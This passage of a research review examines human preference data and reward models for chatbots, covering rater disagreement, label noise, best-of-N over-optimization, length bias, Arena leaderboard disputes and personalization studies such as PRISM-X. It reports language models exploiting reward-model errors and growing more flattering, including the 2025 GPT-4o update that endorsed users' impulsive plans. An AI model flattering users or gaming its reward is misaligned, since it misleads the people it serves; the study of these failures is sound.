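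People can also use the same word to ask for different things. Some participants who asked for truth wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. People who want these different things would sometimes choose different answers.

Participants disagreed about other wishes. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behavior, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed or unclear views. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favor and 23% against. These splits may not reflect opposing camps in the whole group, since about 85% of participants never mentioned human-likeness. If people with strong views are more likely to raise a subject, a continuous range of opinion will look like two camps with almost nobody in between.

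The wishes may also not form stable categories, since two people who coded the same sample of answers reached a kappa of only 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did not look for clusters of participants with the same combination of wishes, although their data would allow it. Even such clusters might not predict choices well, because participants' stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model.

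### Looking for clusters of people

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) comes closest to finding clusters of people with different tastes in AI output. Researchers trained a separate model for each reader of creative writing to estimate how much weight that reader gave to various features of a text, then used k-means to divide the readers into two groups. General readers fell mostly into one group, while a set of readers that included literature students was split between the two.

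The result is consistent with experts reading differently, but the readers came from several datasets with different texts, and the groups partly match the datasets. Two people with the same taste could receive different weights because they read different stories. A fair test would have both groups judge the same new stories.

Studies of attitudes toward AI often find groups that differ mainly in degree and, like the classes of headphone listeners, may be divisions of a continuum. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) reports three profiles that differ in their overall trust in AI compared with people. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) reports four classes of doctoral researchers, including one that is comfortable using AI for almost any research task and a larger one that is uncomfortable with it throughout. It also reports that one class's answers may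 reflect uncertainty or inexperience instead of a distinct attitude. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses four classes because that number scored best on a standard measure of fit.

No study of AI outputs appears to have found clusters of people that pass all three checks. The evidence for a continuum is also thin. PRISM participants' ratings of how important it is for an AI to reflect their values were nearly normally distributed, with an average of 54 out of 100, which suggests that opinions on that question vary gradually rather than forming separate camps. The YouGov survey's single peak is weaker evidence, since random choices would also have produced it.

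Community Alignment is the best dataset to check next for clusters of annotators, because it has many choices per annotator and many shared prompts. A researcher could estimate each annotator's tastes from half of the prompts, look for a gap in the distribution of those tastes, and then test whether group membership predicts choices on the other half better than a continuous score does. If the clusters are real, developers might be able to suit most people with a few versions of a chatbot, but if tastes vary continuously, adjustable settings would make more sense.

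### Who is missing

All three datasets depend largely on people who do paid tasks online. HUMAINE includes only people in Britain and the United States, and its first version did not compare them by gender, education or income. Community Alignment covers five countries, none of them in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. PRISM accepted only English speakers, and Kirk and colleagues say its sample still skews white, Western and educated. About 84% of its participants had already used a language model, directly or within another product.

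The 75 countries in PRISM's description are participants' countries of birth, and many of these countries had very few participants. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, its African participants came from one country and its South American participants from two. The Mistral model's higher rank "in Africa" may therefore mainly describe one country.

Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by simulating panels that pick one model for everybody. Panels of 100 representative Americans generally made better choices for the population than panels of ten or panels of 100 men. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better still on the population average, but their choices were worse for people who were not white, which the average does not show.

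*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a small language model trained on PRISM and Community Alignment. The model tended to favor people's preferred answers less strongly for education groups with few participants, and this barely showed in the overall average because those groups supplied so few comparisons. With only 425 test comparisons per dataset, the figures for the smallest groups are very uncertain. Recruiting similar numbers from each group and then weighting the results to the census, as HUMAINE did, would make such figures more reliable.

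## Tests of pooled models

Researchers usually measure how well a pooled model predicts people's choices by its held-out accuracy. They set some comparisons aside, train the model on the rest, and count how often it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose in the set-aside pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a correct prediction with a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one with a gap of 5.

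Another measure is how closely a reward model's ranking of whole systems matches the ranking from human votes. The results can differ widely from the model's accuracy at predicting individual votes. On the harder prompts in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B picked the voters' choice only 56.6% of the time, the lowest accuracy of any model tested, but its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. A baseline that scored answers only by their length was right more often (59.8%), but its ranking had a correlation of just 0.34. Random errors average out over a ranking, but a preference for length does not, because some systems consistently write longer answers.

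In Frick and colleagues' training experiment, accuracy was the better predictor of how much people liked the resulting language models, with a correlation of about 0.7 on the hard prompts. With only nine models, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any kind of prompt that the reward model judges badly.

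The gains from training were modest. The best of the nine trained models had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original language model, which means voters would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly lower than the original, though within the margin of error.

### Human votes and checkable answers

The second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. Developers often average scores on such prompts with scores for matching human votes, but only the first kind of score can reach 100% if voters disagree.

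*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model with the highest scores below. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a new type of reward model with many others.

| Model | Human votes | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters, largest training set | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| The same model, smaller training set | 77.3% | 83.4% |
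| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Diffusion reward model (2026) | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Length alone | 59.8% (hard prompts only) | 46% |

The top figure dates from July 2025, and no result in Wang and colleagues' September 2026 comparison exceeds it. *DualEval* (2026) reports a similar figure for a proprietary reward model on other Arena votes, excluding ties. That model picked the winner 74% of the time on general prompts and 88% on mathematics, compared with 60% and 71% for a public reward model.

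Nobody has measured the ceiling for PPE's human votes, because that would take several votes on each pair. But the ceiling formula implies that a pooled model can reach 79.8% only if two randomly chosen voters would agree on at least 68% of the pairs. That level of agreement is possible, but it is higher than the roughly 63% between researchers and annotators in the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, where the ceiling would be between 63% and 76%. Arena voters may agree more because the systems they compare differ more in quality. The score would also be too high if any of the test votes were in the training data, which Liu and colleagues gathered from more than 40 public sources. Testing on votes cast after training would rule this out, and Frick and colleagues note that they can collect a new set at any time.

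If the ceiling is near 80%, the best model already predicts human votes almost as well as a pooled model can. On checkable answers, the same model is certainly wrong on 13% of pairs. It may therefore be performing better on human votes, even though its score there is lower.

Other tests also estimate the ceiling that human disagreement sets on a model's accuracy. In *BrowserArena* (2025), new raters judged 25 web-browsing tasks that users had already voted on, and their majority matched the original vote on 63% of questions. Most of the mismatches involved ties, and without ties the match was 100%, so the ceiling depends heavily on how researchers treat ties. For *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues asked professional designers to compare AI-generated posters, logos and other designs. A small model trained on the designers' choices was 61.1% accurate, against an estimated ceiling of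 74.1% for a single designer. No existing model agreed with the majority of the five designers more than 55% of the time. In graphic design, unlike in chat, the weakness of the models therefore currently limits accuracy more than disagreement between raters does.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), the measured performance of a language-model judge also fell as people agreed less with each other. Five people labelled each turn of a conversation. When all five agreed, which happened about a quarter of the time, the judge gave the same verdict in 93% of cases on a two-way scale, but in only 63% on a finer rating scale.

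### Changing the model or the labels

Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues replaced the single score with a range of possible scores, which in their model can have several peaks. The model spread its scores over separate regions for 55% of responses whose human ratings were far apart and 38% of those whose ratings were close. But it was no better at predicting votes. The existing single-score reward model they built on matched 63.1% of PPE's human votes, and their two versions matched 62.5% and 63.0%. This would be expected if voters disagree and the model has no information about who is voting.

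The range of scores was more useful for deciding when to trust the model. On another benchmark, leaving out the 30% of pairs with the least certain predictions raised accuracy on helpfulness from 81% to 88%. An ordinary reward model has a simpler measure of certainty, the gap between the scores it gives the two responses. A fair comparison would leave out the pairs with the smallest gaps.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, better labels helped more than additional data. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data barely improved the reward model. The same annotators then checked three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checks raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points with written guidance for each pair, and to 3.2 with a full protocol that included search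 engines and other tools. Because the average includes benchmarks of correctness, much of this gain may come from better fact-checking. The gain does not mean that the carefully checked labels are closer to what ordinary users like.

### Rankings of everyday concepts

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reward models with a public ranking unrelated to chatbots. On the website EloEverything, users see two items from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose which they rank higher. The researchers collected 1.8 million of these choices from 12,515 users. Each reward model then scored about 7,500 of the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

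Christian and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, tau was 0.29 between a reward model and the public, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, this means that a reward model and the public put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models about 78%. The public ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked around 200th for the public and around 6,600th for the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content led the models to give low scores to words that often occur in offensive text, even when the words are harmless.

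The comparison is not a fair test of how well reward models predict choices between chatbot answers. The public saw pictures and answered a different question, the site's users are not a representative sample of any population, and some items had very few votes. Reward models also learn mostly from full replies, so a bare noun phrase is an unusual input for them.

The agreement between models is the more worrying result. All ten were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family, which may be why they resemble one another. If they share errors, averaging several reward models will keep those errors, and agreement between them is weak evidence that people would agree too. The models still differed strikingly in what they ranked first, which was "Unconditional love" for five of them and "Sports bra" for another.

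### Training on swapped labels

Wu tested how robust reward models are to wrong labels. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (smaller model) | Test pairs ordered differently than by the clean model |
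|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of labels swapped. But the average gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses halved with about 16% of labels swapped, and the larger model's gap halved with about 33% swapped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that accuracy was similarly robust. Its reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, an older benchmark, when trained without label noise, and 80.4% when trained with 25% random noise.

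Accuracy falls so little because random swaps do not usually change which response wins. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A. If a share c of the labels is swapped, the share favoring A becomes

0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × c

When c, the share of labels swapped, is 30%, 62% of the labels favour A. The Bradley-Terry gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair does not change. With enough data, a model could order every such pair correctly as long as fewer than half the labels were swapped. In practice data is limited, and swapping 30% of labels cuts a small majority's lead to 40% of its former size, so the model needs about six times as many judgements to detect it.

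Disagreement in the test labels also hides some of the damage. If each test label matches the majority's preference only 75% of the time, a reward model that picks the majority's preference 10 percentage points less often loses only 5 points of measured accuracy.

A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful. In the example above, a model trained on the noisier labels should be less confident, and the gap would halve with 22% of labels swapped, which is between Wu's two figures. Halving every score also doesn't change which response scores highest. In reinforcement learning, halving the scores weakens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but a developer can adjust the penalty. Changes in the order of responses are better evidence of damage, but part of the 11% at the lowest level of swapping may be ordinary variation, since two models trained on clean data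 would not order every pair the same way.

### Errors on close pairs

Wu also selected the 30% of labels to swap by the size of the gap in each pair, instead of at random. Swapping the pairs with the largest gaps left the reward signal mostly intact, and the smaller model ordered 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal and raised that share to 40%.

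Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what the model learns. In the Bradley-Terry loss, a correctly labelled pair that the model already predicts with 95% confidence moves the scores only a tenth as much as a pair it predicts at 50%. This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the label on the clear pair makes it move the scores almost twice as much as the even pair. Perhaps clear pairs are also more redundant. If thousands of pairs contain insults, a model can still learn that insults are bad from the correctly labelled ones. The subtler differences in close pairs may occur only in other close pairs, so when all of those are reversed, the model has no correctly labelled examples of them.

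People seem to change their minds most often about close pairs, as the chatbot retest suggested. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an unsure rater would reverse only about half. Reversing every label trains a model towards the opposite of what people prefer, rather than just giving it no information, as random labels would. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a bias that pushes most raters the same way on close pairs, such as a preference for longer responses.

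### Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-N selection keeps whichever of N responses a reward model scores highest. This is a harder test of the model than predicting people's choices, because selection is likely to pick any response that the model greatly overrates. Adding candidates can never lower the highest score, so the score of the selected response rises with N whether or not the responses improve.

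Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses without error, and their quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one response in a hundred contains a confident falsehood, which makes its true quality −2, and the reward model scores it 5.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that a false one is among them | Average score of the chosen response | Its average true quality |
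|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.60 | 0.28 |

Quality improves at first because the reward model usually picks a good response from a small set. With 64 responses, nearly half of the sets contain a false one, and the model always picks it. The same model would still be right on about 98% of random pairs. Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall.

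A flawed score does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model that adds the same amount to every score will choose the same responses as a perfect one. The paper cites an analysis of four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor responses that selection can find.

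Wu used best-of-N selection to test the models trained on swapped labels. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model chose the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Wu then scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection by a model trained with no labels swapped raised this score by 0.335. Selection by a model trained with half the labels swapped did not raise it, although that model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses.

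This shows that a reward model's own scores cannot be used to tell whether selection is working. However, the final judge was also a reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the models it judged. If they all wrongly favored long answers, choosing longer answers would count as an improvement. Asking people to compare the chosen responses with random ones would be a better test.

Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem because true quality is known. In Wang and colleagues' tests on PPE, their reward model chose a correct answer 51.2% of the time from two candidates, 56.2% from eight and 57.6% from 32. Going from 16 candidates to 32 added only about 0.3 points. Some of the other reward models they tested levelled off sooner or became worse with more candidates.

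### How much selection the data can support

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known study of over-optimization in 2023. They used a fixed reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. To measure how far selection or training had moved a language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if its responses are as likely as before. For best-of-N it is conventionally

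KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence between the outputs chosen by best-of-n sampling and the original model's outputs is 0.19 nats for two candidates and 3.17 for 64. Gao and colleagues found that true reward at first grew roughly with the square root of this divergence, then levelled off or fell.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also varied the amount of preference data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger reward model, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The greatest improvement achievable this way grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons brings half of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as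 well, and it also implies quickly diminishing returns. The same trend appeared when they made the labels noisy enough that a third of them contradicted the larger model's actual preference.

Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the improvement, which depends on the smaller of the KL distance and a logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer with little data should therefore stop optimizing early, because going further cannot raise the limit and can make the reward model's errors more harmful. Unlike human raters, the judge in these experiments had a single, unchanging taste, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

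Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings. They estimate in advance how much human-rated quality will improve when selection by some other score moves a set of texts a KL distance d from where it started:

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

A depends on how strongly the score correlates with human ratings. B depends on what happens as selection narrows to the highest scores, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. Two scores with the same correlation can therefore produce different results. Estimates of A and B from 30% of the rated summaries, translations and stories predicted the gains on the rest better than the correlation alone did.

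A developer with a few hundred rated responses could use the method to check whether a reward model is worth using at all. But Choi and colleagues tested it only up to a distance of 0.10, a smaller change than choosing the better of two responses produces, so it cannot detect a decline that appears when choosing the best of 64. When they trained a language model, the gain was only about half of what the idealized calculation gave, and they measured it with a reward model rather than human ratings.

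Developers can partly remedy over-optimization by limiting the KL distance, or by combining several reward models and distrusting responses on which their scores disagree. They can also collect new ratings of the language model's current responses and retrain on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

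### Length and style

Length is the easiest feature to exploit, because a language model can always write more. The baseline that used only length agreed with voters on about 60% of hard prompts. On PPE's checkable answers, however, it was right only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and on one set of programming tasks only 31%.

A preference model can prefer longer responses even when raters do not. In Wu's experiment, the model trained with half the labels swapped gave scores that had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. Swapping half the labels made them random, so the preference for length must have come from the underlying model or the training procedure.

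One way to test for such biases is to vary style and substance separately. The RM-Bench benchmark includes hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier Skywork model was right on 89% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Their best new model was right on 98% of the easy pairs and 94% of the hard ones. A reward model can evidently learn not to be misled by style when there is a right answer. The result is weaker evidence about requests for advice or a story, where style may be part of what people want.

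Other corrections work on the data or the scores. Developers can balance the training pairs so that the longer answer wins half the time, but Christian and colleagues cite research in which a length bias appeared even after balancing. On Arena, the operators add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and formatting:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + w × style difference))

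The style correction estimates the weight w together with the scores from the votes, so that a system gets less credit for winning with long or heavily formatted answers. After this correction, a reward model's accuracy on human votes was slightly less useful for predicting which of Frick and colleagues' trained models people preferred, whereas its accuracy on checkable answers was as useful as before. Some of what the reward models had learned from voters was therefore a preference for style. The correction can also go too far, because a longer answer sometimes wins for the useful information it contains.

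### Disputes over Arena

A public leaderboard gives companies a reason to optimize for its voters. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the publicly released version later ranked far lower. Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could see what voters had preferred.

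Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules favored large companies. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and objected that companies could publish their best result and keep the others private. Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures and its simulations. They replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others.

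Both sides are partly right, because picking the best of many versions has two effects. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high by luck alone. Votes cast after the release would gradually correct this. But if the versions really differ, private testing finds the one that voters like most, and it will keep its lead as new votes come in. This is best-of-N selection with human voters as the judges, so it rewards whatever they respond to, including length and charm.

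### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

As with length, training can greatly amplify a slight bias towards flattery, even one that barely affects the reward model's accuracy. Suppose raters choose between two otherwise equal answers and pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.2. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e raised to the difference in their scores divided by the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the odds of an agreeing answer rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If 10% of the language model's answers agreed with the user before training, about 86% would do so afterwards.

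*CriticHack* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Shapira and colleagues that uses a formula of this kind to explain why flattery grows, and notes that best-of-N experiments confirmed the predicted direction.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The model also endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

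Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so it does not prove that the ratings were the cause. Still, a larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, since users liked the answers at the time. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat behavioral problems as a reason to stop a release, even when user ratings are good.

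## Tests of models of individuals, groups and simulated raters

If people have stable tastes that differ, a model with information about the reader should predict that reader's judgements better than a model trained on everyone's judgements pooled together. In the example of two opposed camps, knowing each person's camp would raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. Researchers have tried several ways of using such information, though more often on invented people than on real ones.

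### Ways to model the person

One way is to train a separate reward model for each group of raters and to work out from their choices who belongs where. The developer starts with a provisional grouping, trains a model on each group's choices, and moves every person to the group whose model best predicts that person's choices:

group of person i = the k with the largest Σⱼ ln Pₖ(choice j of person i)

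If one group's model gives each of a person's ten choices a probability of 70% and the other group's model gives each 60%, the log probabilities sum to −3.6 and −5.1, so the person joins the first group. The developer then retrains both models and repeats the process until nobody changes group, as in k-means but with reward models in place of cluster centers.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a simplified version on 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a list of 16 numbers for each person, used these to divide the people into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three figures are close to guessing, so none of the models had learned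 much about summaries, and the result is weak evidence for or against grouping.

A finer method learns a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each user. In the version that Kirk and colleagues tested, called P-DPO, the language model receives ten extra "soft tokens" before the user's prompt. These are learned numbers in the place where words would normally go. For user i they are

eᵢ = w₁ᵢV₁ + w₂ᵢV₂ + … + w_KᵢV_K

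All users share the components V, and only the weights w are personal, so someone with few ratings still benefits from patterns in other people's. Training minimizes a mixture of two losses, each of them the usual one for direct preference optimization:

loss = α × (loss with the user's own vector) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic vector)

The generic vector serves users who have not yet rated anything.

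Other methods store nothing about the person and instead infer the person's taste from a few earlier choices in the model's input. In the simplified transformer that Sun and colleagues analyzed, the probability that someone chooses the first of two new options is 1/(1 + e^−s), where

s = (1/M) Σⱼ zⱼ (dⱼᵀ U d)

Here dⱼ is the difference between the two options' features in earlier choice j, zⱼ is +1 if the person chose the first option and −1 otherwise, and d is the difference between the new options' features. The matrix U, learned from other people, determines how much one kind of difference counts as evidence about another. Each of the M earlier choices in effect counts as a vote, so if the person chose the longer answer twice before, both choices count toward the longer answer now.

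This model and a small GPT-2 were both correct about 93% of the time on invented people who resembled those in training, but only 78% and 69%, respectively, on those who did not. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on 42 real people who chose between lotteries for snacks. Given 16 earlier choices, it correctly predicted 63% of the choices of people held out of training as a new type, and 71% when it also had their response times. However, its input included each participant's ratings of the snacks, which gave it a good deal of information about their tastes.

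Kirk and colleagues note that published tests of personalization typically use simulated users. Their examples include the tests of P-DPO and Personalized Soups, a method that merges separately trained models. A simulated user with a written persona has the clear, stable taste that these methods assume, so success with such users does not show that real people have it.

| Design | What it learns about a person | Real people in the tests described here |
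|---|---|---|
| Reward model per group | Which group's model fits best | 21 annotators of summaries |
| Vector per user | Weights on shared components | 530 returning PRISM participants |
| Scale correction | How the person uses the rating scale | 1,394 PRISM participants |
| Examples in context | Nothing stored, only recent choices | 42 people choosing snacks, 60 readers of fiction |

### Correcting how people use the scale

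Developers can correct for raters' different uses of a scale even without fixed anchors. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does so by fitting a straight line for each rater:

rating = a × (reward model's score) + b

The slope a measures how far a rater spreads their ratings, and the offset b how generous they are. A line fitted to a handful of ratings will be unreliable, so the method moves each estimate toward the average for all raters, which statisticians call shrinkage:

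corrected value = ω × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average of all raters)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10 and one person's six ratings give an estimated slope of 20. If τ² is 25 and V is 75, ω is 0.25 and the corrected slope is 12.5. With 24 ratings, V would fall to about 19, ω would rise to 0.57, and the corrected slope would be 15.7.

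Raj tested the method on ratings from PRISM that had played no part in fitting the lines.

| Correction | Typical error on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everybody | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| A separate line with shrinkage | 23.3 |

The last figure is 8.6% lower than the error with one line for everybody. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, and this part of the gain remains even if the reward model's scores are shuffled at random, so the method mainly learns how generous each rater is.

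The correction is a line with a positive slope, so it leaves the scores in the same order and can't improve predictions of which response someone will prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it, and best-of-N selection would also pick the same response. The Bradley-Terry loss used in training depends on the size of the gap between scores, and the correction lowered it by 5.7% on average. But the median change was close to zero, so a minority of unusual raters accounted for the gain.

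Shrinkage predicted better than the common line only when a rater had supplied at least five ratings, and it predicted worse with about three. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that these raters may include people with unusual but genuine ways of rating, especially those who have given few ratings.

### PRISM-X

PRISM-X, the study that brought PRISM participants back after two years, tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own past ratings. The 530 participants lived in 52 countries, and each compared four models without knowing which was which:

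- a generic eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1
- the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences together
- the same model fine-tuned with P-DPO, which used the vector learned from the participant's own ratings
- a generic Llama model with a written profile of the participant in its prompt

The profile contained demographic details, either alone or with a summary by GPT-4o of the person's earlier preferences. Half of the participants who received this fourth model had a larger version, with 70 billion parameters.

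Participants went through four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote one opening message, picked the best reply from four models, and then talked with all four for at least two minutes. Finally, they ranked and rated the conversations and said how much they would pay for each model.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
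|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, personal | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Generic with written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, even on emotional wellbeing, a topic absent from the original data. The personal and pooled models differed much less from each other. The results imply that, in a direct choice between first replies, people would pick the pooled model over the generic one about 57% of the time, but the personal model over the pooled one only about 53% of the time. The preference for the personal model over the pooled one was borderline significant (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). It was not significant in the final rankings (p = 0.31), although the ratings showed a significant difference of 1.5 points.

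Even this small advantage may not come from knowledge of the individual, because P-DPO also changes the training procedure and adds tokens to the input. Giving some participants another person's vector would separate the two explanations. But the experiment might also understate the value of personal data. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if people returned with the same interests and style as before, the pooled model could already have learned what people who ask such questions tend to like.

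The poor result for written profiles is specific to these models, and the researchers caution that larger commercial models probably make better use of such profiles. Replies in the written-profile condition were also the shortest. First replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, the profiles no longer had a clear disadvantage in choices or rankings.

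Length also explains a good part of the benefit of fine-tuning. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose a first reply. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' extra 49 characters would raise their odds of being chosen by about 25%, most of the pooled model's 31% advantage over the generic model. The personal model's advantage was 46%, and some of it remained after adjustment for length.

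Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher on flattery, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as a friend) and 0.46 higher on specificity. After adjustment for length, a one-point increase in flattery went with a participant rating 2.3 points higher, compared with 1.1 for relationship-seeking and 4.9 for specificity. Multiplying these figures suggests that flattery added about one point to the average rating and specificity about two. Training on personal data does not prevent this problem, since a person also rates flattery more highly.

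### What personal information adds to prediction

Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured the value of personal information more directly in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), using 29,347 first responses that 1,396 participants had rated in the original PRISM data. Their pooled model used features of the text such as length, formatting and refusal language, along with which language model had written the response and where the response appeared on the screen. It put 65.8% of pairs in the same order as the participant's ratings, and the researchers then tried to improve on that.

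| Change to the pooled model | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add requests from the person's written feedback | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past ratings of each language model | +0.13 |
| Add the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Add personal weights on the text features | −0.02 |
| Add the person's stated priorities, combined with the text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
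| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Written feedback was the only type of added personal information whose 95% interval was entirely above zero (0.02 to 0.24), and the researchers did not correct that interval for their twelve comparisons. Adding demographics made predictions worse, presumably because the model learned coincidental patterns among the people in its training data.

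Personal weights slightly reduced the squared error of predicted ratings but did not improve the ranking of responses. In Raj's test, too, they helped more with the level of ratings than with their order.

The stated priorities failed partly because people describe what they want in terms that differ from those in the model. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality and creativity. Chen and colleagues paired each attribute with a measurable feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. People who gave an attribute high priority did not give clearly more weight to the matching feature. But they did give higher ratings to language models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute.

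The priorities were somewhat related to behavior, but the text measures poorly captured what people perceived. The density of numbers and names had almost no relation to how factual a response seemed, while longer responses seemed more factual. A rater who asks for facts may therefore end up favoring longer responses.

More concrete requests were a better guide. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The researchers used simple rules to find these requests, and an independent coder's check suggests the rules caught only about a fifth of them. A better way of reading the feedback might add more than 0.13 points.

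### Small differences or too little data

These results may mean that people differ too little for personal models to matter, or that each person supplied too little data for a model to learn how they differ.

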